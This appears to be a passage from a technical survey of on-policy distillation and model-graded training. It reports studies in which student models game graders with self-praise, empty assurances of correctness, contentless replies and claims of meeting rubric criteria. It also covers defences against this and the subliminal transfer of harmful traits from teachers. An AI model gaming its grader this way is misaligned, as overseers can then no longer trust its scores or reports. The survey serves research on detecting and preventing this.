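|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric grade only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for good wishes | – | 43.2 |

Self-praise did the most damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that another language model judges, the self-praising student from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the student trained on the rubric grade alone. The planted bonuses were large and consistent, so these runs show how a student responds to a bias but don't measure how biased ordinary graders are.

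A grader might also prefer text like its own. Wang's mathematics results don't suggest that this was a major problem there, since a Qwen student fooled Qwen graders no more than it fooled Llama and OLMo graders of similar size. However, the experiments weren't designed to test for this preference, and differences in the graders' skill could hide a modest one.

Some students learn to raise their scores by adding claims that a response is good, without improving it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen3-4B-Base model graded its own solutions by the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30 to over 90 percent. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer must be right.

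*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in students trained with rubrics for science questions. One student began with SFT on responses from a teacher that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. By the end of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of the student's responses for claiming to meet the requirements or describing their own quality. When the same grader rescored the flagged responses and was told to ignore such claims, the student's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A student that began with on-policy distillation from a rubric-aware teacher had only 1.7 percent of its responses flagged, and its score fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

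Wang and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches a student to copy claims of compliance from the teacher's text, which the grader then rewards. This would favour on-policy distillation as preparation for grading. But rescoring only flagged responses can miss other exploits. When GPT-4o-mini graded every response and had to quote supporting text, students prepared with distillation had a much smaller lead, scoring 0.735 to 0.682 at 3 billion parameters and 0.829 to 0.815 at 7 billion.

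A grader can accept a response that contains no solution, even when the grader has the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the student's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. These responses contained only generic phrases like those used to introduce reasoning, yet a 72-billion-parameter grader kept marking them correct.

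### Which flaw a student finds first

A student can exploit a weakness in the grader only if it sometimes writes text that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the share of the student's responses that show a flaw by the share of those that the grader wrongly accepts. If the student writes 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 2 percent of them and fools the grader 60 percent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A flaw that appears in 1 percent and fools the grader 90 percent of the time earns about 2.3, so the student should exploit it later, if at all.

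In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the student first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The flaw that most often fooled the grader came first in only six of them. Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, and the advantage formula may explain this. If an exploit is the only one of eight responses to earn a reward, its advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65. If it is one of seven that earn a reward, as on an easy prompt, its advantage is 0.38.

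This lets developers audit a student and grader together before training. It also explains why a more accurate grader can be less safe. One grader tested was more accurate than the model it came from, but students exploited it in all three runs on hard prompts, compared with one of three for the original model.

The prediction covers only the first exploit, because the student's habits change once training reinforces that exploit. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the flaws with SFT. The untrained student showed them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and without planting, it did not exploit them within 300 steps. The results are therefore better evidence of the order in which students find flaws than of how often students exploit them in ordinary training runs.

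### Penalties and stronger graders

A penalty for diverging from a reference policy limits how far a student can follow a flawed grade. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the grade, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference writes the short, better response from the length example 90 percent of the time and the long one 10 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the long response's half-point advantage in grade raises its probability to 94 percent. With $\beta = 1$, its probability rises to only 15 percent. The stronger penalty would equally hold back a response that really was half a point better.

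In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward depended on how far the student had moved from its starting point, regardless of the size of the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues also found that a KL penalty didn't prevent over-optimisation.

A stronger grader makes fewer mistakes for the student to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the rubric criteria newly marked as satisfied by the grader were rejected by all three frontier models. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the student trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the student trained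 with GPT-OSS-120B improved until the end. It might still have declined with more training, as happened with Liu and colleagues' larger graders.

Strong graders are also expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a gold grader only for periodic checks because it cost about 20 times as much as the training grader.

### Several graders or a critic

Averaging several graders' scores should help if the graders make different mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* averaged the scores of the student itself and three frozen models from other families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed as before, because the student found empty reasoning that most of the graders accepted. Zhao and colleagues found that asking one grader several times and taking the majority vote didn't reliably stop it from accepting contentless responses, and sometimes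 made the problem worse.

Another option is to show the grader an argument against the response. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics with the weaker Flash Lite as the grader. In distillation the grader is usually the stronger model, but using a weaker one makes this a demanding test of the defence. The Flash model also learned to write critiques of solutions, and received a higher reward for them when the grader rejected the solution.

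Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell while the reward rose. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7 percent, and accuracy held up much better afterwards. A verifier gave 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training with a verifier. Training with the critic was slower because only half of each batch improved the solutions. In early experiments, the critic also learned to exploit the grader's preference for length, and its increasingly long critiques won almost every time. Limiting them to 150 words fixed this but left less room for a careful argument.

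### Known answers and changing rubrics

When *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* gave the grader the correct answer for 10 percent of prompts, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With 1 percent, it declined only slightly. This takes little effort where such answers exist, and a verifier can use the same answers to check the grade. It helps less with open-ended writing, and Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run shows that a grader can fail to use the answer it is given.

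Rubrics are a more natural choice for open-ended tasks, but they don't prevent over-optimisation. Liu and colleagues gave their graders rubrics written by the gold grader. Agreement with the gold grader rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but students still exploited the graders. Yang and colleagues also found over-optimisation when they trained Qwen3-8B with medical rubrics. The training grader's score on a separate set of questions rose to 72 percent, while the gold grader's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell over the next 360 steps.

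One defence is to leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. Between steps 400 and 600, dropping about half the criteria raised the average gold score from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on scientific ones.

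The method needs no extra calls to the grader and barely changed the reward on the training task. But it slows the decline without preventing it. On the scientific questions, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. It also can't add a penalty for false claims if the rubric lacks one.

### Retraining the grader

A grader can become less accurate as the student's responses change, so generative adversarial distillation keeps updating its discriminator. *EvoRS* (2026) argues for checking any grader on the responses the student writes during training.

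Zhao and colleagues retrained a grader on 180,000 examples, including 20,000 response openings labelled as wrong. The new grader almost never accepted the responses with no content in their tests, even ones unlike those in the training data. Its agreement with human judgements stayed high, so it hadn't simply become stricter.

After such a repair, the student can start exploiting another flaw. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw with a rule, and each time the student exploited a different one. Multiplying each flaw's frequency by its false-acceptance rate correctly predicted the new flaw in three of the four runs. A developer may therefore have to repeat the audit after every repair, using fresh responses with reliable labels.

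Updating a grader doesn't help if the updates add no new information about quality. In shorter runs in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the current version of the student and a frozen copy of the initial student worked about equally well as graders. A longer run that used the current version as its grader collapsed.

### Stopping early

Stopping training near the peak of the student's true performance avoids most of the damage and saves compute, but the teacher's scores don't show where that peak is. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer without correct answers can't easily choose the best checkpoint. Periodic scores from a stronger grader take extra resources, but they help if the student hasn't learned to exploit that grader too.

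Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for training with rubrics that takes less compute. They show the student the rubric, let it write responses, and compare the log-probability it gives those responses with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference shrinks as the student learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. When the difference stops shrinking, the student has probably stopped learning anything useful from the rubric.

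In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' score. With the weak grader, the training grade was still rising at the end of training, long after the student's responses had stopped improving. Checking the signal requires no outside model, but it works only if the rubric describes a good response. With the strong grader, the signal kept improving until near the end of training, even on the medical questions, where judges without the rubric preferred the untrained student.

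## Teachers whose scores are wrong, and checks against them

A student can also get worse by learning what the teacher's scores reward, without exploiting anything. A teacher may give a high probability to a plausible but wrong solution, and a low probability to a correct solution that it wouldn't have written. In the second case, ordinary on-policy distillation trains the student to stop using a method that works.

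### Using a verifier to decide when to trust the teacher

*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (RG-OPD) uses a verifier to choose which responses the student learns from. For each response, let $L_T$ and $L_S$ be its log-probabilities under the teacher and the student, and let $A$ be its GRPO advantage, based on the verifier's rewards. The gate is

$$g = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } L_T>L_S\\ 1 & \text{if } A\le 0 \text{ and } L_T<L_S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

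The loss is the average reverse KL over the tokens of all responses with $g = 1$. Suppose the student gives a correct response a log-probability of −30 and the teacher gives it −40. Ordinary distillation would make this response less likely, but RG-OPD leaves it out of the loss. It also leaves out a wrong response if the student gives it −30 and the teacher gives it −25.

The method trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student with a 14-billion-parameter teacher. With responses of up to 1,024 tokens, the student averaged 46.9 on six benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for ordinary reverse KL. With about 8,000 tokens, the averages were 53.7 and 50.9, and the untrained student scored 45.6. At the shorter length, the instruction-following score fell from 52.1 to 48.6.

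The gate probably discards most correct responses and tends to pass wrong ones, because the teacher usually assigns a response a lower probability than the student does. This follows from the average of $L_T - L_S$ on the student's own text, which is the negative of the reverse KL. During training, the share of tokens that passed fell from about 90 to 70 percent. The paper attributes this to a shrinking gap between the models, but a student that answers more questions correctly would produce the same decline. The formula also treats a group of responses that are all correct as failures, because their advantages are all zero.

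Lin and colleagues apply the verifier to single tokens, so they can keep part of a response. In their method, on-policy distillation with verifiable reward (OPDVR), each token's reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases}\max\!\big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\big) & \text{if the response is correct}\\[4pt] -\max\!\big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}\big) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

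| Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Ordinary advantage | OPDVR, correct response | OPDVR, wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.41 | +0.41 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.41 | 0 | −0.41 |

In the museum problem, the mistaken "12" still gets a penalty, and the final "60" can't get a reward even if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. The correct "24" can't get a reward either, because the verifier evaluates only the whole response.

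OPDVR protects a good token less than the table suggests. Suppose two tokens both lead to correct answers. The student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Ordinary distillation lowers the first token's logit by 0.16. OPDVR removes the direct penalty on the first token but still rewards the second, which lowers the first token's logit by 0.12. If the second token leads to a wrong answer, OPDVR gives neither token a reward or penalty, so the student keeps its preference.

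OPDVR adds no settings to tune, and its rewards work with other policy-gradient algorithms such as GRPO. Lin and colleagues report that it beat ordinary on-policy distillation on all six reasoning benchmarks they used. But every reward is zero once the student matches the teacher, so the verifier can't improve the student further unless the developer adds a separate reward for correctness.

### Weighting tokens by what the student can do next

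A teacher can also favor a step that works for the teacher but not for the student. Suppose a student can solve a quadratic equation with the standard formula or by factoring, and chooses each half the time. It succeeds 60 percent of the time with the formula and 20 percent with factoring. The teacher is good at factoring and chooses it 80 percent of the time. Forward KL would raise the student's logit for factoring by 0.3, even though the student usually fails when it factors.

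Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, weight each of the teacher's choices by its effect on the student's chance of success. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the student's expected reward if it writes token $a$ after prefix $h$ and then finishes the response itself, and let $V(h)$ be its expected reward if it also chooses the token itself. Their method, advantage-based on-policy distillation (AOPD), maximises

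$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\text{student}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{teacher}}\Big[\big(Q(h,a)-V(h)\big)\log \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\Big]$$

In the example, $V$ is 0.4, so the advantages are +0.2 for the formula and −0.2 for factoring. The update raises the formula's logit by 0.1 and lowers factoring's by 0.1.

Measuring $Q$ directly would require new student responses after every token the teacher might choose. Sabbaghi and colleagues show that the responses the student has already written are enough for an unbiased estimate. With $\tilde R$ as a response's reward minus a baseline, and $H$ as its length in tokens, the estimate is

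$$\hat J(\theta) = \frac{\tilde R}{H}\sum_t\Big[w_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{teacher}}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)\Big],\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid h_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the student that wrote the response. After a success, the update favours the student's tokens, especially those to which the teacher also gives high probability, over the teacher's alternatives. After a failure, it does the reverse. Sabbaghi and colleagues cap $w_t$ at 4 so that a few rare tokens can't dominate.

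In the AOPD experiments, a Qwen3-1.7B student learned from a Qwen3-4B-Instruct teacher. AOPD had the best single-attempt accuracy on three of four mathematics tests, leading the other methods by 2.4 points on AIME 2024 and 3.3 on AMC. On coding, AOPD was best on HumanEval with one attempt, but GRPO was best with ten, and forward-KL distillation was best on a test covering several programming languages. The lead on AIME 2024 is less than one problem out of 30, and AOPD sampled its training responses at a lower temperature than ordinary distillation did.

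The estimate is unbiased but noisy because all the tokens in a response share one reward, as in REINFORCE. AOPD therefore loses some of the precision that made token-level distillation attractive. Like RG-OPD and OPDVR, it also needs a verifier, so it can't be used for most open-ended writing.

### A teacher that becomes less useful

The same teacher can help a student early in training and hold it back later. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to transcribe page images exactly as printed, including misspelled words, which models often correct. The teacher was a copy of the student's base model, fine-tuned on 200,000 transcription examples. Its prompt contained the correct transcription but not the image.

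The researchers trained a Qwen3.5-2B student with a verifier alone and had the teacher score its responses at several checkpoints. They counted a score as helpful if the teacher gave a correct token at least 0.1 more probability than the student did, or a wrong token at least 0.1 less. They counted it as harmful if the teacher gave a correct token at least 0.1 less, or a wrong token at least 0.1 more. As the student's accuracy on misspelled words rose from 7.18 to 98.06 percent, the ratio of helpful to harmful scores fell from 12.57 to 0.114.

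Some of this decline was inevitable, because a student that makes few mistakes leaves little for a teacher to correct. But the teacher also made more mistakes. Where the student had written a correct token, the teacher's most likely token was wrong 9.5 percent of the time at step 100 and 42.9 percent at step 300. Harder words don't seem to explain this, because between steps 200 and 300 the student got only 501 more of these tokens right, while the teacher's errors on correct tokens rose by 1,497. The changes in the student's prefixes probably made the teacher less reliable.

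Wang and colleagues' method, GAD-RL, combines GRPO with distillation and gradually withdraws the teacher. It turns distillation off for a prompt if any of the student's responses earns a reward of at least 0.95. Otherwise, it multiplies the distillation loss by

$$f(\bar R)=\frac{e^{-\kappa\bar R}-e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward for that prompt and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the teacher's influence fades. The factor is 1 when the average reward is 0, and only 0.018 when it is 0.9. GAD-RL also reduces the loss at tokens where the student gives the teacher's favourite little probability. The table shows the percentage of altered words transcribed correctly on CHAOS-Bench, a set of academic pages.

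| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Verifier only (GRPO) | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| GRPO plus distillation at a fixed weight | 55.5 | 41.7 |
| GAD-RL | 59.9 | 56.4 |

Adding the teacher at a fixed weight helped one student but made the other much worse. With a weight that shrank steadily over training, the first student scored 56.9, so adjusting the weight to the student's success seems to work better than following a schedule. Removing the 0.95 cutoff lowered the score only to 59.3, so most of that benefit came from the gradual reduction.

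### Why a stronger teacher may help less

Some teachers are a poor match for a student from the start. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* trained a Qwen3-1.7B-Base student with each of two teachers of similar overall accuracy. One was the standard Qwen3-4B without its long reasoning phase, and the other was Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning. The second teacher produced the better student. It had a higher overlap ratio at the start of training, meaning that more of its most likely tokens were also among the student's. The overlap ratios later converged, but the gap in accuracy between the two students remained.

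The paper attributes the difference to compatible "thinking patterns". Another possible cause is that the standard Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base use different stop tokens. A teacher trained directly from a base model may well have kept the student's stop token.

Compatibility isn't enough if the teacher has no new capabilities for the student to learn. The paper also distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One came from the same training process as the student, and the other was that teacher after further reinforcement learning. Distilling from the second closed a much larger share of the gap between student and teacher. A similar comparison with Qwen3 models had the same result.

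Using a teacher from an earlier stage of training can even undo what a student has learned. In the paper's experiments, when JustRL-1.5B was the student and its teacher was the DeepSeek model it had been trained from, its accuracy fell almost exactly to its level before reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. For this student, the two teachers provided nearly the same training signal despite their difference in size.

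In successful runs, the overlap ratio rose from 72 to 91 percent, while in failed runs it stayed about the same. Training only on the overlapping tokens worked as well as using the student's full top-k set. A low overlap ratio that doesn't improve is therefore a useful warning, and measuring it doesn't require a verifier. SFT on the teacher's text helped, and so did using prompts from the teacher's training data. However, using those prompts made the student's responses much less varied, so the paper recommends mixing in other prompts.

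*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) suggests a different remedy for mismatched models. It trains on responses the student wrote before training instead of sampling new ones throughout. This method beat ordinary on-policy distillation in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs, by as much as 13.6 percentage points, and ran up to 11.4 times as fast. According to the paper, a mismatched student's text becomes less like the teacher's as responses grow longer, so the method also trains on shorter contexts. Part of the gain may come from those shorter contexts rather than the fixed responses.

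### One teacher for both stages

Many developers use one teacher to write the SFT responses and another to score the student afterwards. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, argue that both stages should use the same model, a condition they call teacher consistency. They trained students with different combinations of teachers and measured the students' accuracy on AIME 2024. The Qwen3 teacher was Qwen3-8B for the smaller student and Qwen3-32B for the larger one.

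| Student | SFT responses from | Scores from Qwen3 | Scores from QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | QwQ-32B | 61.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-32B | 68.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | QwQ-32B | 65.0 | 66.5 |

Each teacher worked best with a student that had learned from that teacher's text. The advantage ranged from 0.4 to 4.2 points, and the smallest of these could easily be noise.

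Wu and colleagues also prove that a mismatch between the SFT teacher and the scoring teacher can change the gradient by at most $G\sigma_\Delta$, where $G$ limits the size of a single token's gradient and $\sigma_\Delta$ measures how much the two teachers' log-probabilities differ on the student's responses. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that the change is harmful. The objective in ordinary on-policy distillation contains only the scoring teacher, so the SFT teacher affects where the student starts but not which policy is best. A mismatch also isn't always serious. Thinking Machines used QwQ-32B for SFT and a different teacher for scoring, and the student still gained ten points on AIME 2024.

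Using the same teacher for SFT and scoring mattered more for Lightning OPD than for ordinary on-policy distillation. Lightning OPD samples one response to each prompt from the student after SFT, stores the teacher's log-probability for every token, and trains on this fixed set, so the teacher doesn't have to run during training. For the 8-billion-parameter student, this cut training from 120 to 30 GPU hours and gave a score of 69.9, compared with 68.5 for the ordinary method. Switching to QwQ-32B for the scores lowered Lightning OPD's result by 6.8 points and the ordinary method's by 3.7. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also keeps the teacher consistent, preparing a separate SFT student for each one.

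### Training the teacher on student prefixes

A developer can train the existing teacher to continue the student's unfinished work instead of looking for a better teacher. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut off the initial student's responses at various points and had the teacher finish them without changing the student's text. The teacher received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trained it only on the text it had written.

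The researchers then froze the teacher and used it to train the student. During this stage, the teacher also wrote part of some responses. It took over when its most likely next token was one that begins a reconsideration and no such token was among the student's top five. After a limited continuation, the student resumed writing.

With a Qwen3-1.7B student, the method, Prep-OPD, averaged 47.65 percent on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.37 for ordinary on-policy distillation. The teacher for the ordinary method was also trained with reinforcement learning, but it started each problem from the beginning. Much of the 8.28-point difference seems to come from the handoffs, because Relay-OPD, an earlier method that also uses them, reached 45.35 with the ordinary method's teacher. Training the teacher on student prefixes, the main difference between Prep-OPD and Relay-OPD, added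 2.30 points. A similar gap appeared in averages over three random seeds. The same prepared teacher also helped a 0.6-billion-parameter student, which scored 30.80 compared with 29.64 for Relay-OPD, although none of the prefixes came from that student.

*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) tests the idea without handoffs. It trains the teacher on continuations of the student's responses and then runs ordinary on-policy distillation. Average student accuracy improved in all three teacher-student pairs, although the smallest gain was 0.82 points and the paper didn't repeat the runs with different seeds. One Qwen3-4B teacher became less accurate at solving problems from the beginning, yet its student improved. In the pair where ordinary distillation had stalled, the original teacher was hardly better than the student at finishing the student's responses. A developer can check for this before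 training by having both models finish the same partial student responses and comparing their accuracy.

### Inherited preferences for popular items

A teacher can also pass on a bias that accuracy doesn't reveal. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (Yi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend products or films by generating a short sequence of tokens that identifies each item. A teacher that has seen popular items more often gives their tokens more probability. The student learns this preference, generates more popular items, and then gets less training on the others.

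On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, Yi and colleagues varied how many of the teacher's most likely tokens the student learned from at each step. With more tokens, the student recommended more popular films but its overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the difference.

Their main results are less consistent. They compared how heavily each model recommended popular items with how often users chose those items. A ratio of 1 means a model recommends popular and less popular items in proportion to demand. The table shows each model's distance from 1.

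| Dataset | SFT | On-policy distillation | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688, a wholesale site | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Beauty products | 13.2 | 16.1 | 12.4 |
| Pet supplies | 9.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| MovieLens | 5.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Ordinary on-policy distillation moved further from 1 than SFT on two datasets but closer to 1 on the other two, so it doesn't always make the bias worse, even though a teacher's preferences can clearly influence the student. The problem also occurs outside on-policy training. *Unbiased Knowledge Distillation for Recommendation* (2022) describes older distillation methods amplifying a teacher's preference for popular items.

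HERO, Yi and colleagues' method, uses one teacher for popular items and another for the rest. For each training example, the teacher for the correct item's group provides the probabilities. The student also trains on the correct sequences for less popular items, which it would rarely generate itself. On 1688, with only the popular-item teacher, the distance from 1 rose to 2.74. With only the other teacher, it stayed at 0.48, but the share of page views with a correctly predicted click fell from 58.2 to 54.6 percent. In a 15-day test on the site, HERO increased sales by 3.4 percent over the existing recommender (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 6.1). The test didn't compare HERO with ordinary on-policy distillation.

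### Subliminal learning

A teacher can pass some traits to a student through text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a preference for owls, and have it respond to unrelated prompts. They then fine-tune a student on the responses and ask it about the trait. In the best-known example, the teacher wrote only sequences of numbers, yet the student came to prefer owls. Students also picked up harmful behaviour from numbers, code and written reasoning, even after the researchers had filtered the text.

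Cloud and colleagues theorize that a student that starts with nearly the same parameters as its teacher moves towards the teacher when it learns to imitate any of the teacher's outputs. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies a version of their experiment in which a small image classifier acquires its teacher's trait by matching extra outputs unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect in language models to one direction in the teacher's internal activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote the training text almost eliminated the transfer.

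Two groups have since tested whether traits also pass through a teacher's scores on text that the student wrote. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, describe their experiment as the first such test. They fine-tuned teachers to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The students started from the same well-behaved models that the teachers were fine-tuned from. In on-policy distillation, a student wrote responses to harmless prompts and received only the teacher's log-probability for each token.

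The table shows how often a Llama-3.1-8B student gave coherent but harmful responses after training. The student's rate was 6.7 percent before training, and the teachers' rates averaged 83.3 percent.

| Training | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | About 30% |

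The general prompts asked for things like advice and tutoring, so the teacher's scores could directly favour worse advice. The mathematics problems are a stricter test of subliminal learning. Training on them produced much less harmful behaviour, even with more than six times as many prompts, but the rate was still well above 6.7 percent.

Filtering the text didn't prevent the transfer. In a further test, Askin and colleagues removed misaligned student responses before each update, which discarded 15 to 20 percent of the samples. After the same number of epochs, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter. The teacher's preferences still affect the scores on the responses that remain after filtering.

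*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested harmless preferences in much smaller models. The researchers trained a Pythia-160M teacher on invented documents about how much people love a certain animal. The student continued ordinary passages of text, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the animal. They compared this student with one whose teacher had read documents without animals. The preference transferred through the teacher's probabilities. A few hundred passages, used repeatedly, produced about 90 percent of the effect of 20,000.

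Much of this signal was fairly easy to see. The teacher gave animal words more probability even where the student's text didn't mention animals. When Tang and colleagues excluded 43 animal-name tokens from a loss based on the teacher's ten most likely tokens, the transfer dropped sharply but didn't disappear.

They also found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures, but a shared starting point made the effect much stronger. In their experiments with number sequences, among students that showed a stronger preference than every control, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student started as the same model, and 0.8 points when their initial parameters and the order of their training data both differed.

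Abilities can transfer this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. The student learned to make these predictions by matching the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, even though a filter had removed digits and words related to the task.

A developer can test a teacher for known faults before using it, but may not think to test for an unexpected trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method for finding and blocking inherited traits without knowing in advance what they are. Askin and colleagues also showed that distillation can repair misaligned students. With a well-behaved teacher, they returned to nearly their original behaviour, even though the prompts weren't about safety.
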